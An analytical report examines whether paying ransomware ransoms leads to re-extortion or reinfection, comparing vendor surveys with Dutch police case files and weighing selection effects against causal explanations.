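# Do Ransom Payments Invite Repeat Attacks? The Evidence and Its Meaning for AI Incident Policy

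## How digital extortion works and what a payment is for

Digital extortion is the crime of breaking into a computer system and demanding money to undo the damage or keep it from getting worse. Its best-known tool is ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. Police forces and security agencies urge victims not to pay, many of them arguing that paying makes another attack more likely. People repeat this claim far more often than they measure it. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025), in *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, knew of no earlier study that had estimated how often criminals come back for more money after a payment.

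Victims have little time to look into the question themselves. Voce and Morgan (2026), in *Victim decision-making during ransomware attacks*, interviewed 33 Australians, most of them about attacks unconnected with work, and found that the ransom messages usually set deadlines of between 48 hours and seven days. Organisations sometimes move faster, and one Dutch service company paid about €300,000 in 2020 after two hours of negotiation. Victims therefore rely on what the police, an insurer or a hired adviser tells them.

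On 3 December 2026, the UK's Cabinet Office announced in *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) a payment ban (a law that forbids some or all victims to pay a ransom) covering the public sector and operators of critical infrastructure. Medium and large organisations will have to report attacks within 72 hours of discovering them and again after 28 days, according to Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*. The government dropped an earlier proposal to make victims obtain a licence before paying. The ban is based on the expectation that criminals will leave alone organisations that cannot pay.

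### Encryption, stolen data, or both

Early ransomware locked single devices and mostly demanded a fixed ransom. In *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency credit CryptoLocker, a 2013 program, with making the crime a viable business by combining strong encryption with payment in cryptocurrency. By 2018, the agencies say, criminals were turning to larger organisations, where they could lock a whole network and demand much more.

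Businesses then got better at restoring their own files, and the criminals added a second threat. In double extortion, they encrypt the files and also threaten to publish stolen copies. Some only steal the data and demand money not to publish it, which is called data-only extortion. The choice depends on what will hurt the victim. Criminals tend to encrypt the systems of a logistics company, which cannot work without them, and to steal data from a healthcare provider, whose patients expect privacy.

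The payment rate, meaning the share of victims in a stated group that pay, seems to be much higher for encryption than for data-only extortion. For *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), the security company Sophos surveyed 2,158 IT and security managers whose organisations had suffered an attack. Attackers encrypted data in 56% of cases, and 48% of the victims with encrypted data paid. For data-only extortion, the incident response firm Coveware reported a payment rate of 15% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest it had recorded, in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). The rate was higher when the method was new. In *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026), Coveware estimated that close to 25% of victims paid in the first mass campaign by a group called Cl0p, which hit more than 100 organisations through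 one file-transfer product. The gap between 48% and 15% is only a rough guide, because one figure comes from a survey of managers and the other from one firm's clients.

The European police agency Europol, by contrast, reports in *IOCTA 2026* (2026) that criminals now press victims mainly by threatening a leak. It says many victims are more willing to pay to prevent publication than to recover files, because modern companies are better prepared for losing data than for having it published. The two accounts may be compatible, since most victims of data theft may now refuse to pay while a few with unusually sensitive files pay a great deal. Coveware attributes a jump in the average payment in the same quarter to a handful of very large sums, driven largely by a campaign against prominent law firms.

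### Who takes part

The group named in headlines about a ransomware attack may not have carried it out. Under the most common arrangement, called ransomware as a service, the group supplies the software, a site for publishing stolen data and often a chat system for negotiating. A criminal known as an affiliate uses these tools to carry out the attack and shares the proceeds with the group. When LockBit ransomware hit Royal Mail, the group denied responsibility until it worked out which of its affiliates had done it. Affiliates are in demand and can bargain over their share. Those working with Qilin, a dominant group in 2025, keep 80–85% of each ransom.

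Earlier in the chain, access brokers buy stolen passwords in bulk or scan for weak systems, check which of these lead into a real company, and sell that access for thousands of dollars. Some set up a second way in as a backup. Europol counted more than 120 active extortion brands in 2025. Many were short-lived, and the same people were behind several of them.

A victim who pays makes a deal with the affiliate and the group. The broker has promised nothing and may still have working access that it could sell to someone else.

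An incident response firm investigates the break-in for the victim, helps restore systems and often negotiates or supplies a negotiator. An insurer may cover the ransom, the revenue lost during the outage, or both, and will often recommend the response firm. In the Dutch data, insurance did not predict whether victims negotiated or paid, although critics accuse insurers of encouraging payment. Meurs and colleagues suggest that cover for lost revenue lets a company withstand a longer outage, which would offset the temptation to spend the insurer's money on a ransom.

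### From break-in to payment

Meurs, who works for the Dutch police, and his co-authors divide the bargaining into six stages: whether the attacker negotiates, whether the victim answers, whether the attacker offers a discount, how large the discount is, whether the victim pays, and what happens afterwards. They test this sequence on 481 attacks on organisations between 2019 and the start of 2023, drawn from police files and the records of one incident response firm. In 119 of these attacks, about a quarter, the victim paid. They also analyse 237 negotiation chats involving 23 groups.

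The break-in comes before all this, as "Stage 0". Half the attacks in the Sophos survey began with a malicious email or phishing, 23% with stolen credentials and 18% with a software flaw. Most criminals collect access wherever they can get it and sort the victims by value later, but a group called Silent Ransom targets law firms. Its members phone the firms posing as IT support, and have walked into offices in the same disguise. Coveware forecast in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) that the campaign would reach most of the hundred largest law firms in the United States. Once inside, attackers look for valuable data, copy it, often destroy the backups, and may then encrypt what is left, and many organisations notice nothing until the end.

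The attacker then demands payment. Negotiating takes time, so a small victim may get a low, fixed price, while a larger one gets contact details and a high opening figure. Victims with more revenue were more likely to answer. Those with an incident response firm were also more likely to answer, by a wider margin, while those with fully recoverable backups were much less likely to.

An extortion group's opening claims can be unreliable. In one chat, a negotiator for the Akira group first said the group was preparing a list of the data it had taken. A few messages later, the negotiator said the group had taken no data, asked for $1,000,000 to unlock the files, and offered to decrypt two or three of them as proof that it could. When the victim asked whether the price was negotiable, the negotiator invited a counteroffer.

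Discounts mostly go to victims who keep talking. In the 43 shortest chats, of ten messages or fewer, no victim got a discount or paid. In the 22 chats with more than 100 messages, 86% of victims got a discount and just under half paid. Victims who intend to pay have good reason to stay in the conversation, so these figures don't show that talking leads to payment. In the police and response-firm cases, negotiations that lasted more days ended in payment less often.

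The "pricing paradox" of the title is that victims who faced a high opening demand and then a discount paid more often than victims who faced a low, fixed price. The difference arises because only some cases reach a discount. In those cases, the attacker thought the victim worth the trouble, the victim answered, and the two sides kept bargaining. After the researchers controlled for conversation length and discount size in the chats, a larger opening demand made payment less likely.

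Organisations that pay differ from those that refuse even before the payment, and these differences can be mistaken for effects of paying. Statisticians call this a selection effect. For example, payers more often lack usable backups, and an organisation without backups may have other weaknesses that make a second intrusion more likely. Anyone comparing what later happens to the two groups has to account for such differences first.

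A victim who agrees to pay sends cryptocurrency. The criminals divide it among themselves, move it through many small transactions to hide the trail, and convert it to ordinary money through exchanges, some of which are complicit. The payment may be illegal if the recipient is under sanctions.

In the sixth stage, the attacker either keeps the bargain or demands more. A further demand over the same intrusion or stolen data after the victim has paid is called re-extortion. It brings in money at once but damages the group's reputation, because the response firms and insurers that advise many victims will remember the broken promise. Reputation probably explains why the researchers found that attackers kept most bargains, at least as far as victims could tell.

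### A key and a promise

A victim can test a decryption key. Criminals will often decrypt a sample file before payment, and within days of paying the victim learns whether the software works. But the NCSC and three British insurance bodies point out in the NCSC's *Guidance for organisations considering payment in ransomware incidents* that decrypting a complex network takes time, and that an organisation with both a key and backups may recover faster from the backups.

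Victims also pay to keep stolen data private, in return for the criminals' promise to delete it. Copies are easy to make, and no outsider can check whether any remain. The Counter Ransomware Initiative's *CRI guidance for organisations during ransomware incidents* (2024), which 39 countries endorsed, tells victims that they are unlikely to be able to confirm deletion. The NCSC adds that criminals may sell the data on, or repeat the threat months or years later. Police files and surveys can show fairly well how often decryption keys fail, but a broken deletion promise may come to light only when data surfaces or police seize a server. A low count of broken promises is therefore weak evidence that criminals keep them.

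The criminals' silence does not settle the victim's legal position either. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), holds in its *Malware and ransomware* guidance that paying does not reduce the risk to the people whose information the criminals took. The ICO will not lower a penalty because the victim paid. LockBit's negotiator tried to pressure Royal Mail with the prospect of a data protection fine, but paying would not necessarily have prevented one.

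Neither purchase fixes the weakness that let the attackers in, so the payer remains open to reinfection, a new intrusion by the same group or another. The UK government's *Ransomware Sanctions guidance* (2023) mentions victims who paid, recovered their files, and then received a ransom demand from a different criminal who had used the same weakness.

### The advice against paying

Official notices are similar, but they differ on whether paying a ransom makes the payer a target again. The FBI's current *Ransomware* page states that the bureau "does not support paying a ransom", that payment does not guarantee the return of any data, and that it encourages criminals to target more victims. It does not warn that the payer in particular will be hit again. The NCSC's *Ransomware attack* page, as it stood in April 2026, warned that those who pay are "more likely to be targeted in future". *Ransomware*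 (2021), a card from the US cyber security agency CISA, is more cautious, noting that some payers have reported "being targeted again" and, separately, that criminals have pressed some for more money.

Taken apart, the usual case against paying comes to four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Who makes it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Payers suffer further attacks | NCSC, CISA, UK government | The later history of payers and of similar refusers |
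| Criminals do not delete the data | NCSC and Counter Ransomware Initiative, as a warning not to trust the promise | Seized servers; data that surfaces after payment |
| Payers spend more | None of the agencies above | Total bills of payers and of similar refusers |
| Payments fund further crime | FBI, NCSC, CISA, Counter Ransomware Initiative | Whether attacks fall when payments fall |

The third claim is widely repeated alongside the official advice but is not part of it. The NCSC and the insurers suggest only that a victim work out the cost of each option.

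The first three claims concern the victim's own interest, and the fourth concerns everyone else's. A company whose factory is at a standstill could accept that its ransom will fund attacks on strangers and still decide that paying is cheaper. For a payment ban, the fourth claim matters more. If payments finance and encourage extortion as a whole, a government has a reason to forbid them even if the criminals never return to a victim who paid.

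## What counts as a repeat attack and how often it happens

The warning that payers get attacked again covers four different events: a second demand over the same data, a demand from the criminals' former partner, who kept a copy, a return through a security flaw that nobody fixed, and a later attack by an unrelated group. Estimates range from 3.5% of all victims to 83% of payers, partly because researchers counted different events.

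Both kinds of demand count as re-extortion when they follow a payment, and both kinds of break-in count as reinfection. A victim can lower the risk of reinfection by repairing its systems, but re-extortion depends on whether the criminals keep their word.

### Four events with one name

Suppose a furniture maker pays €50,000 to unlock its servers, but the key it receives opens only three of them, and the attackers demand more money for the other four. This is the plainest form of re-extortion, in which the group goes back on its agreement without a new break-in.

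A former partner can make a second demand because the group and its affiliate may each hold the stolen files. Suppose a clinic pays a group to delete patient records, and the affiliate who stole them falls out with the group over the proceeds. Three months later, he sends the clinic a few records as proof and demands money himself. This is also re-extortion, but the clinic may well describe it as an attack by somebody else because it doesn't recognize the name.

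Something similar happened to customers of the software company Klue in June 2026. According to Coveware, a new group called Icarus stole their sales records through Klue, and someone reportedly paid to have the data deleted. A separate criminal group later turned out to have the victims' names and samples of the data. Coveware does not explain how the second group got them, so that group may have been a partner of Icarus, a buyer or another thief.

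Some repeat attacks use the same way in as the first. Suppose a wholesaler pays, gets its files back and reopens without changing the stolen password that let the attackers in. Two weeks later, somebody locks the files again. This is reinfection whether the original group returned or an access broker sold the password a second time. The security company Cybereason describes a real case in its 2021 report. An organisation that had reportedly paid millions was attacked again by the same criminals two weeks later, because it had not worked out how they first got in.

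A later attack by a different group may have nothing to do with the ransom payment. For example, a college might pay in 2024 and rebuild its network, only for an unrelated group to get in in 2026 after an employee opens a malicious attachment. Most organisations face some risk of such an attack every year, including those that have never paid a ransom.

Some cases are harder to place:

- A group doubles its price because the victim missed a deadline. The victim has paid nothing yet, so this is still one negotiation, although a manager might remember it later as a second demand.
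- A company refuses to pay, restores its backups without cleaning the network, and finds its files locked again within days. The attackers arguably never left, but Meurs and colleagues count such cases as reinfection.
- A supplier pays for deletion, and the thieves then write to its customers. The customers have paid nothing, so for them this is a first demand, even though the supplier thought it had bought silence for everyone.

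Published accounts of real attacks often lack the details needed to classify them. CBS News' *80% of ransomware victims suffer repeat attacks, according to new report* says ransomware hit Pitney Bowes twice in less than a year and the Australian logistics company Toll Group twice within three months. The dates alone don't show whether the second intruder used the same way in as the first, or whether either company had paid a ransom.

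### The 80% figure

The figure people usually quote for repeat attacks after payment comes from Cybereason, which sells security software. For Cybereason (2021), the polling firm Censuswide surveyed cybersecurity professionals, 44% of them in the technology industry. Among those whose organisations had paid a ransom, 80% reported another attack.

The next edition, Cybereason (2022), again reported a repeat-attack rate of 80%. In it, 68% of respondents said the second attack came less than a month after the first, and 67% reported a higher demand. An unrelated attacker is unlikely to strike by coincidence within a month, so much of this 80% is probably re-extortion or re-entry through the same security gap.

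Censuswide's survey for Cybereason (2024) covered only people whose organisations had suffered a breach in the previous 24 months. Of these organisations, 84% had paid a ransom, and 78% of the payers had suffered another breach. In the full report, Cybereason describes the 78% as "breached again" in one place and "held to ransom again" in another. These are different events, since an intruder can break in without demanding money.

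Cybereason's figures are 36% for repeat attacks by the same actor and 42% for those by a different one. These add up to the headline figure of 78%, so they must be shares of all payers. Infosecurity Magazine's *78% of Organizations Suffer Repeat Ransomware Attacks After Paying* (2024) treats them as shares of the payers who suffered a second attack, which would leave about a fifth of that group unaccounted for. Cybereason made the same mistake in 2021, when its figures of 46% and 34% also added up to the headline figure, 80%.

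If the figures are shares of all payers, respondents believed the original attackers were behind about 58% of repeat attacks in 2021 and 46% in 2024. Europol found that the same people often run several extortion brands, so a victim can easily mistake an old attacker for a new one.

### Whether the 2024 figures fit together

The published 2024 figures are inconsistent. If 84% of the organisations paid and 78% of those suffered another breach, then 66% of the whole sample (0.84 × 0.78) suffered more than one, plus any refusers that were breached again. But Cybereason also announced that only 56% of the organisations had suffered more than one ransomware attack in 24 months. In a sample of 1,008, the gap is nearly 100 organisations, too many for rounding to explain. Even if all the organisations in that 56% had paid, they would make up only two-thirds of the payers, not 78%.

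At least two things could explain the gap. Some of the second breaches may not have involved ransomware, in which case the 78% is not a rate of repeat extortion. Or some organisations may have paid over an attack that happened before the 24-month period, with only the later attack falling within it. The 78% would then cover a longer period of unknown length.

Cybereason reports that "82% were breached again within a year", but only 78% of payers had a second breach at all. The 82% must therefore be a share of that group, which means about 64% of payers were breached again within a year.

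### Other surveys of payers

CrowdStrike, which also sells security software, surveyed IT and security decision-makers for its 2025 *State of Ransomware Survey*, and 78% reported a ransomware attack in the past year. The survey has the highest repeat-attack figure, with 83% of payers reporting "another attack from the same or different threat actor". That wording covers both kinds of reinfection, and a respondent could reasonably choose it for a renewed demand as well. CrowdStrike lists the answer among the "consequences" of paying and presented it in a press release under the heading "Paying Ransom Fuels Repeat Attacks".

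CrowdStrike also points to another possible explanation, which is that only 38% of victims had fixed the specific problem that let the attackers in. Vanson Bourne, which ran the survey, describes the resulting report as "supporting commercial momentum and go-to-market efforts". That purpose gives the sponsor a reason to prefer a broad definition of "attack", though it doesn't make the answers false.

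Semperis (2024), from another security software company, counts payments instead of attacks. Censuswide also ran this survey, according to Claims Journal's *Ransomware Study*. Of the organisations attacked in the previous 12 months, 78% had paid, and 72%, apparently of those that paid, had done so more than once. A victim in that group could have paid one gang twice, first for a decryption key and then for a promise to delete stolen data, or paid two gangs a year apart.

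The number of organisations that paid four times or more is unclear. Semperis reports that 33% of those that had paid repeatedly did so, which works out at about 19% of attacked organisations, whereas Cybersecurity Dive (2024) reported 32% of attacked organisations.

Semperis also found that 74% of attacked organisations, including those that refused to pay, had been attacked several times within the year, many of them within a single week. Attacks that close together may be stages of one operation. ITPro's *Nearly one-third of ransomware victims are hit multiple times, even after paying* covers a survey by Barracuda Networks, another security company, which found that only 31% of victims had been attacked more than once. In Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026), the share of organisations that paid had fallen to 59%, while 69% of respondents said criminals had targeted them several times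 in a year.

Proofpoint, also a security company, asked a narrower question that comes closest to measuring re-extortion. Its *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026) found that 54% of affected organisations had paid, and 37% of the payers had faced a second demand. The survey covered 953 security professionals, but not all of them worked for victims, so the 37% is based on a much smaller group.

The answers seem to come from a question with several options. IT Brew's *Paying a ransom doesn't stop cybercriminals* reports that 56% of payers regained access after one ransom, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *Bad news — paying a ransomware demand might cause hackers to come back*, adds that 2% never regained it. Together with the 37%, these figures add up to 95%. If respondents could choose only one answer, a victim who got its files back and then faced another demand had to choose which of the two to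 report.

The figure varies a lot between countries. It was 22% in the UK, according to SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026). Proofpoint put it at 48% in India and above half in Australia. These national figures probably rest on very few organisations. If respondents were spread evenly over the 12 countries, about 80 would be in the UK. Even if all 80 worked for victims and 58% of those victims paid, there would be about 46 payers, and 22% of 46 is about ten.

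The insurer Hiscox also found that nearly a third of payers were asked for more money after the first payment, according to TechRadar's *80% of firms that experienced a ransomware attack have paid up*. An earlier Hiscox survey, covered in The Star's *Companies hit by ransomware often targeted again, research says* (2022), found that 36% of payers were "hit again", less than half of Cybereason's figure for the same year on a similar question.

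Tarre (2026), in *Many ANZ ransomware victims still pay, study finds*, reports another 36% figure, from a survey by the data protection company Commvault in Australia and New Zealand. In that survey, 36% of payers considered the payment a failure, either because the attackers did not restore access or because they later demanded more. The figure can't be used as a rate of re-extortion, because failing to restore access involves no new demand.

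### The Dutch case files

Meurs and colleagues used case records rather than managers' recollections. They began with 525 attacks reported to the Dutch police and 116 handled by a response firm. They removed attempted attacks, attacks on individuals and duplicates, which left the 481 attacks described earlier. They then searched the records by hand for faulty keys, renewed demands and new infections.

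Attackers demanded more money after at least 9 of the 119 payments (7.6%). They typically claimed that the first payment covered only some of the servers, or invented an extra fee. In 2020 a manufacturer paid about €6,000, was immediately asked for €4,500 more, and recovered all its files after paying again. In 2021 another company paid €10,000, and the attacker then demanded about €1.3 million, claiming the price was €10,000 per server. The company refused, although it had no backups, and spent €2.5–3.5 million on recovery. The researchers altered these amounts slightly to protect the victims. Most of the nine victims had no usable backups, which left them little power to resist. None of the demands concerned stolen data that the attackers had failed to delete.

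Reinfection occurred in 17 of the 481 cases, or 3.5%, which the paper's introduction gives as 3.6%. The denominator here is all victims, including the three-quarters who refused to pay. The 17 cases break down as follows:

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| The victim restored backups without fully cleaning its systems, and a new infection followed within days | 2 |
| A later attack, in which the victim did not pay | 7 |
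| A later attack, in which the victim paid | 7 |
| A later intrusion that the victim caught before encryption, about 18 months after the first | 1 |

Both victims who were reinfected immediately had refused to pay the first time. Of those reinfected later, some had paid in the first attack and others had not. No victim who paid was reinfected within a year, whereas Cybereason's figures imply that about 64% of payers were.

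The paper does not give a reinfection rate for payers alone, but its figures set an upper limit. If all 15 later victims had paid the first time, which the researchers rule out, they would make up 13% of the 119 payers. Adding the nine renewed demands brings the total to 20%, the highest rate that the Dutch records could support for repeat attacks of every kind. That is about a quarter of the rate that Cybereason and CrowdStrike report.

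### Why the figures are so far apart

| Source | Sample | Event counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybereason, 2021 | 1,263 professionals, 7 countries | Another attack | None stated | 80% of payers |
| Cybereason, 2022 | 1,456 professionals, 9 countries | Second ransomware attack | None stated | 80% of payers |
| Cybereason, 2024 | 1,008 professionals at breached organisations, 4 countries | Another breach | First breach within 24 months | 78% of payers |
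| CrowdStrike, 2025 | 1,100 decision-makers, 7 countries | Another attack by anyone | None stated for the repeat | 83% of payers |
| Semperis, 2024 | 900 professionals, 4 countries | More than one payment | 12 months | 72%, apparently of payers |
| Proofpoint, 2026 | 953 professionals, 12 countries | Second extortion demand | About a year | 37% of payers |
| Meurs and colleagues | 119 payers in case files | Renewed demand after payment | 2019–2022 | 7.6% of payers |
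| Meurs and colleagues | 481 victims in case files | Another ransomware incident | 2019–2022 | 3.5% of all victims |

Part of the gap comes from how the surveys word their questions. Surveys that ask about a second demand mostly find rates of about a third, and the highest rates come from asking about "another attack". People who work in security may use that phrase for a phishing email that a filter caught, while the Dutch researchers excluded attempted attacks from the start.

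The time window does not help explain the gap. The Dutch records span four years, so they cover about two years on average after a victim's first attack, at least as long as most of the surveys do. A longer period should produce more repeat attacks, but the Dutch study found far fewer.

A bigger reason is probably who answers the survey. Meurs and colleagues cite an estimate that 1.3% of large Dutch companies and 0.6% of medium ones suffer a ransomware attack in a year. In CrowdStrike's sample, 78% had been attacked in the past year, sixty times the Dutch rate for large companies. Differences between countries and years surely don't explain a gap that large. Either the survey attracted people with an attack to report, or respondents used the word "attack" loosely. The 78% is also close to the 83% of payers who were attacked again, so the 83% may be weak evidence about the effect of paying.

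Payment rates differ in the same way. In the Dutch files, 25% of victims paid, compared with 54% in Proofpoint's survey and 84% in Cybereason's 2024 survey. Cybereason's payment rate is so high that its sample is unlikely to represent victims in general. All of its respondents worked for organisations that had at least 500 employees and had been breached.

The Dutch figures have the opposite weakness. They undercount repeat attacks because only about 40% of Dutch ransomware attacks are reported to the police. If a victim who reported one attack had the same 40% chance of reporting the next, the true reinfection rate would be about 9% rather than 3.5%. That is still far below the survey rates, but well above the 2.6% risk that a large company would face over two years at the ordinary Dutch rate.

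Renewed demands are probably undercounted as well. A company that has already reported an attack to the police may not report a later demand, and one that has paid a group under sanctions has a reason to keep quiet. Meurs and colleagues present their nine cases as a minimum. Chance alone could not explain the difference from Proofpoint's 37%, because nine cases out of 119 are compatible with an underlying rate of roughly 4% to 14%.

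A reasonable range for re-extortion among payers in general is therefore from about 8%, which is probably too low, to about a third, which is probably too high. This range is less useful to a victim who pays only to keep data private. The Dutch records stop at the start of 2023, and all nine renewed demands in them concerned locked files or invented fees. Proofpoint's figure is more recent, but it combines demands over locked files with demands over stolen data.

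## Whether payment causes the repeat attack

Even if a third of payers do face another demand or another attack, the payment may not be the reason. The usual explanation is that paying marks an organisation as one worth attacking again. For that to lead to a new break-in, four things have to be true:

1. Criminals learn that the organisation paid.
2. They keep that knowledge or pass it on.
3. They use it to choose whom to attack.
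4. The organisation is still open to attack when they come.

Re-extortion is much easier to explain than reinfection, because the criminal who took the money knows who paid and may still have the files or some of the keys. Only victims who paid can be re-extorted, so the open question is how often criminals break the deal. The debate over whether payment causes repeat attacks is mostly about reinfection.

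### From a payment to a new target

The group and its affiliate always know who paid. Other criminals usually don't, because victims negotiate in private. Groups normally publish stolen data from victims who refused to pay, so a rival reading their sites learns which organisations were broken into and probably didn't pay. Payers are more likely to be among the many victims who aren't listed. *Between crossovers* (2024), a Hacker News article by two researchers at the security company Orange Cyberdefense, reports that when police took down the ransomware group Hive in 2023, it turned out to have five or six times as many victims as its site listed.

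Affiliates can take what they know with them when they change groups, though, and the Orange researchers found that 54% of extortion brands disappear within six months. Among 11,244 victims listed between 2020 and March 2024, they found over 100 that had appeared a second time, on the same group's site or another's. One group, Snatch, regularly reposted victims that others had listed first. One victim appeared on the sites of ALPHV and Qilin on the same day. The researchers suggest that a repeat listing may reflect a new attack, reuse of the stolen data or access, or an affiliate taking the victim to a second group. They could not tell which, because they matched victims by name and, for ethical reasons, did not download the stolen files. By July 2024, Orange (2024) had counted over 200 cases, some with long gaps between listings, which it took as a sign of a new attempt.

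These cases are good evidence that stolen data and access circulate, but poor evidence that criminals share records of who pays, because most of the victims had probably not paid. A criminal who knows of a reliable payer also has a reason to keep the name secret.

The weakest step in the causal argument is the claim that criminals choose a target because it paid before. Most criminals collect access in bulk and sort it afterwards, and the Orange researchers call the crime a "volume game". An earlier payer would then come to their attention when its stolen password did, like any other company. Knowing about the payment might persuade them to go ahead with the attack or demand more. A list of payers would be more useful to a group that picks its victims in advance, as Silent Ransom does with law firms.

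There is much better evidence that victims stay open to attack. Most victims in CrowdStrike's survey had not fixed the problem that let the attackers in. In a 2025 survey by Barracuda, 21% of victims said the attackers had left a backdoor or another way to keep their access. Most of the seven Dutch victims who paid after a later attack had networks without internal barriers, which let the intruders find and destroy the backups. At least two other Dutch victims had bought better backups after the first attack and recovered from the second without paying.

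But victims who refuse to pay have the same security gaps. Payment would add to the risk only if it made victims less likely to close those gaps. For example, a company with a working key might unlock its old machines and carry on, while one without a key has to rebuild. This is plausible, and it would not require any criminal to know about the payment. But refusers can be careless too, as were the two Dutch victims who were reinfected within days.

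### Flag and boost

Criminologists have faced the same problem with burglary. A burgled house is more likely than others to be burgled again, and *Repeat Victimisation* (Pease, 1998), a review for the UK Home Office, sets out two explanations. On the "flag" account, the first burglary only reveals a risk that already existed. For example, a lovely house without visible security on the edge of a poor area attracts burglars before and after the first break-in. On the "boost" account, the first burglary raises the risk, because the burglar now knows the layout, remembers what he couldn't carry, or has taken a key.

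Pease compares this to a sports team that loses its first two matches. If it lost the second because it is a poor team, the coaches need new players, but if the first defeat destroyed its confidence, they need to rebuild that. Similarly, if a ransomware victim was attacked again because of its weak security, refusing to pay would not have protected it.

Part of the evidence for boost comes from burglars. Pease reports that in interviews in West Yorkshire, 86 of 186 people with burglary convictions admitted repeating some kind of crime against the same target. They said that the first time had been easy, that the owners had replaced the stolen goods, or that they now had a buyer for something they had seen. In another study, almost half the burglars said they had gone to a house because another offender had burgled it and told them about it. This is the closest parallel to criminals sharing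 the names of payers. But the burglars in that study said they returned to houses because of low risks, high rewards and easy access, whereas a criminal who heard about a ransom payment would learn mainly about the reward.

Statistical studies find both effects. Tseloni and Pease's *Repeat Personal Victimization* (2003) analysed personal crimes reported to a US survey over three interview periods. Lasting differences between people and households explained part of the repetition, but an earlier crime still predicted a later one after controlling for those differences. Morgan's *Repeat Burglary in a Perth Suburb* likewise found both long-term risks and a short-term influence from earlier burglaries.

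Lasting differences in risk between companies can produce a high repeat rate on their own. Pitcher and Johnson (2011), in *Exploring Theories of Victimization Using a Mathematical Model of Burglary*, describe how this happens when researchers pool targets whose risks differ but stay constant. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 companies are well protected and have a 1% chance of a ransomware attack each year, while the other 100 are badly protected and have a 20% chance. In the first year, about 29 companies suffer an attack, nine of them well protected and 20 badly protected. In the second year, about four of those 29 suffer another. That is 14%, nearly five times the average for all 1,000 companies, although no company's risk has changed and none has paid a ransom.

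The speed of repeat attacks doesn't show which account is right either, because Pease notes that both can explain quick repeats. *Ransomware on the Move* (Winterfeld, 2023), written for the internet company Akamai, reports that victims of multiple groups were almost six times more likely to suffer a subsequent attack within three months of the first. SC Media's *Ransomware victims clobbered by repeat attacks* applies this figure to every organisation hit by ransomware, but Akamai's wording suggests that it covers only those attacked by several groups. If so, it shows when second attacks come, not how common they are. Akamai also identified victims from leak sites, so most had probably refused to pay.

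Unlike burglary, ransomware involves a payment that may add to the risk from the break-in itself. The break-in can boost the risk of another attack whether or not the victim pays, since the intruder learns the network and may leave a backdoor or sell the access. Comparing payers with refusers can separate the payment's effect from the break-in's, whereas comparing victims with organisations that have never suffered an attack would mix them.

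### The missing figure for refusers

Cybereason's finding that 80% of payers were attacked again therefore doesn't show whether paying raises the risk, lowers it or has no effect. If 40% of refusers were attacked again, paying might have doubled the risk. If 80% were, paying made no difference, and if 90% were, paying may have helped. The rate among refusers in surveys of this kind is probably high too, since 74% of all attacked organisations in the 2024 Semperis survey reported several attacks.

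Unlike the surveys of payers alone, Barracuda's *The Ransomware Insights Report 2025* (2025) gives enough data to calculate repeat-attack rates for both payers and non-payers. Vanson Bourne surveyed 2,000 security decision-makers in April and May 2025, and 1,146 of their organisations had suffered a successful attack in the previous 12 months. Of these victims, 31% had suffered two or more attacks and 32% had paid a ransom. The payment rate was 29% among those attacked once and 37% among those attacked repeatedly.

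The 37% is easy to misread. It is the share of repeat victims who paid, whereas the warning concerns the share of payers who became repeat victims. Applying the percentages to the 1,146 victims gives approximate numbers for each group:

| | Payers | Refusers | All victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack | 236 | 555 | 791 |
| Two or more attacks | 131 | 224 | 355 |
| Total | 367 | 779 | 1,146 |
| Share with two or more | 36% | 29% | 31% |

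So payers were about 1.25 times as likely as refusers to have suffered repeated attacks. The gap of seven percentage points is probably not just chance, although sampling error alone means the true gap could be anywhere from about one point to 13. It is still far smaller than most readers would expect from the 80% figure.

Even this modest ratio may overstate the effect of paying, because a victim of two attacks has had two chances to pay. Suppose paying had no influence on later attacks. If every victim had an independent 29% chance of paying in each attack, half of those attacked twice would have paid at least once (1 − 0.71² = 0.50). If each organisation always made the same choice, the share would be 29%. The reported 37% lies between these two figures, as one would expect if paying had no effect.

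Barracuda does not state whether its question about payment covered every attack or, like several of its other questions, only the most serious one. If it covered only the most serious, repeat victims' extra chances to pay matter less. Barracuda also does not report whether victims paid before or after their other attacks. Some of the 131 repeat victims who paid must have paid only in their last attack, and those payments cannot have caused the earlier attacks.

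The previous edition of the survey has the same weakness. In Barracuda's *Repeat ransomware attacks* (2023), the payment rate rises from 31% for victims attacked once to 34% for those attacked twice and 42% for those attacked three or more times. The company warns that other attackers may target an organisation once they know it is willing to pay. But the rate would also rise if each attack gave victims another opportunity to pay. In the 2025 report, Barracuda more cautiously calls targeting "one possible explanation".

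The Dutch case files also include both payers and refusers, but the published results don't show how many of the reinfected victims had paid. Meurs and colleagues conclude that payment was "likely not a determining factor" because some of the 14 victims who suffered a successful later attack had paid the first time and others had not. A quarter of all the Dutch victims paid, so we would expect three or four of the 14 to be earlier payers if payment made no difference, and five or six if it doubled the risk. The evidence is weak because a mixture is likely in both cases and 14 victims are too few to tell them apart.

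### Backups and the decision to pay

The gap in Barracuda's survey could also be a selection effect. The best documented difference between payers and refusers is the state of their backups. In *Ransomware Economics*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues analyzed 382 attacks from an earlier set of the same Dutch records. They treated payment as two decisions, whether to pay and then how much. Having recoverable backups and using an incident response firm had the most influence on whether victims paid. Insurance and data theft made the ransoms larger but did not make payment more frequent.

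According to the University of Twente's *UT maps decision-making processes of victims of ransomware*, organisations with recoverable backups were up to 27.4 times less likely to pay. This is probably an odds ratio, which makes the difference look larger than the percentages do. On that reading, if half the victims without recoverable backups paid, about 3.5% of those with them would have paid. The effect is very large either way. The later Dutch study found that backups that failed or restored only part of the data made no detectable difference to payment.

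Some evidence suggests that organisations with poor backups also have poor security in general. Sophos' *The impact of compromised backups on ransomware outcomes* found that victims whose backups were compromised were almost twice as likely to pay. Attackers also encrypted data more often in these organisations, which Sophos thinks may reflect weaker resilience overall. Barracuda found in 2023 that repeat victims were less likely to recover from backups. If poor backups and poor security do go together, the same organisations would tend to pay and to be attacked again, even if payment did not cause the repeat attack.

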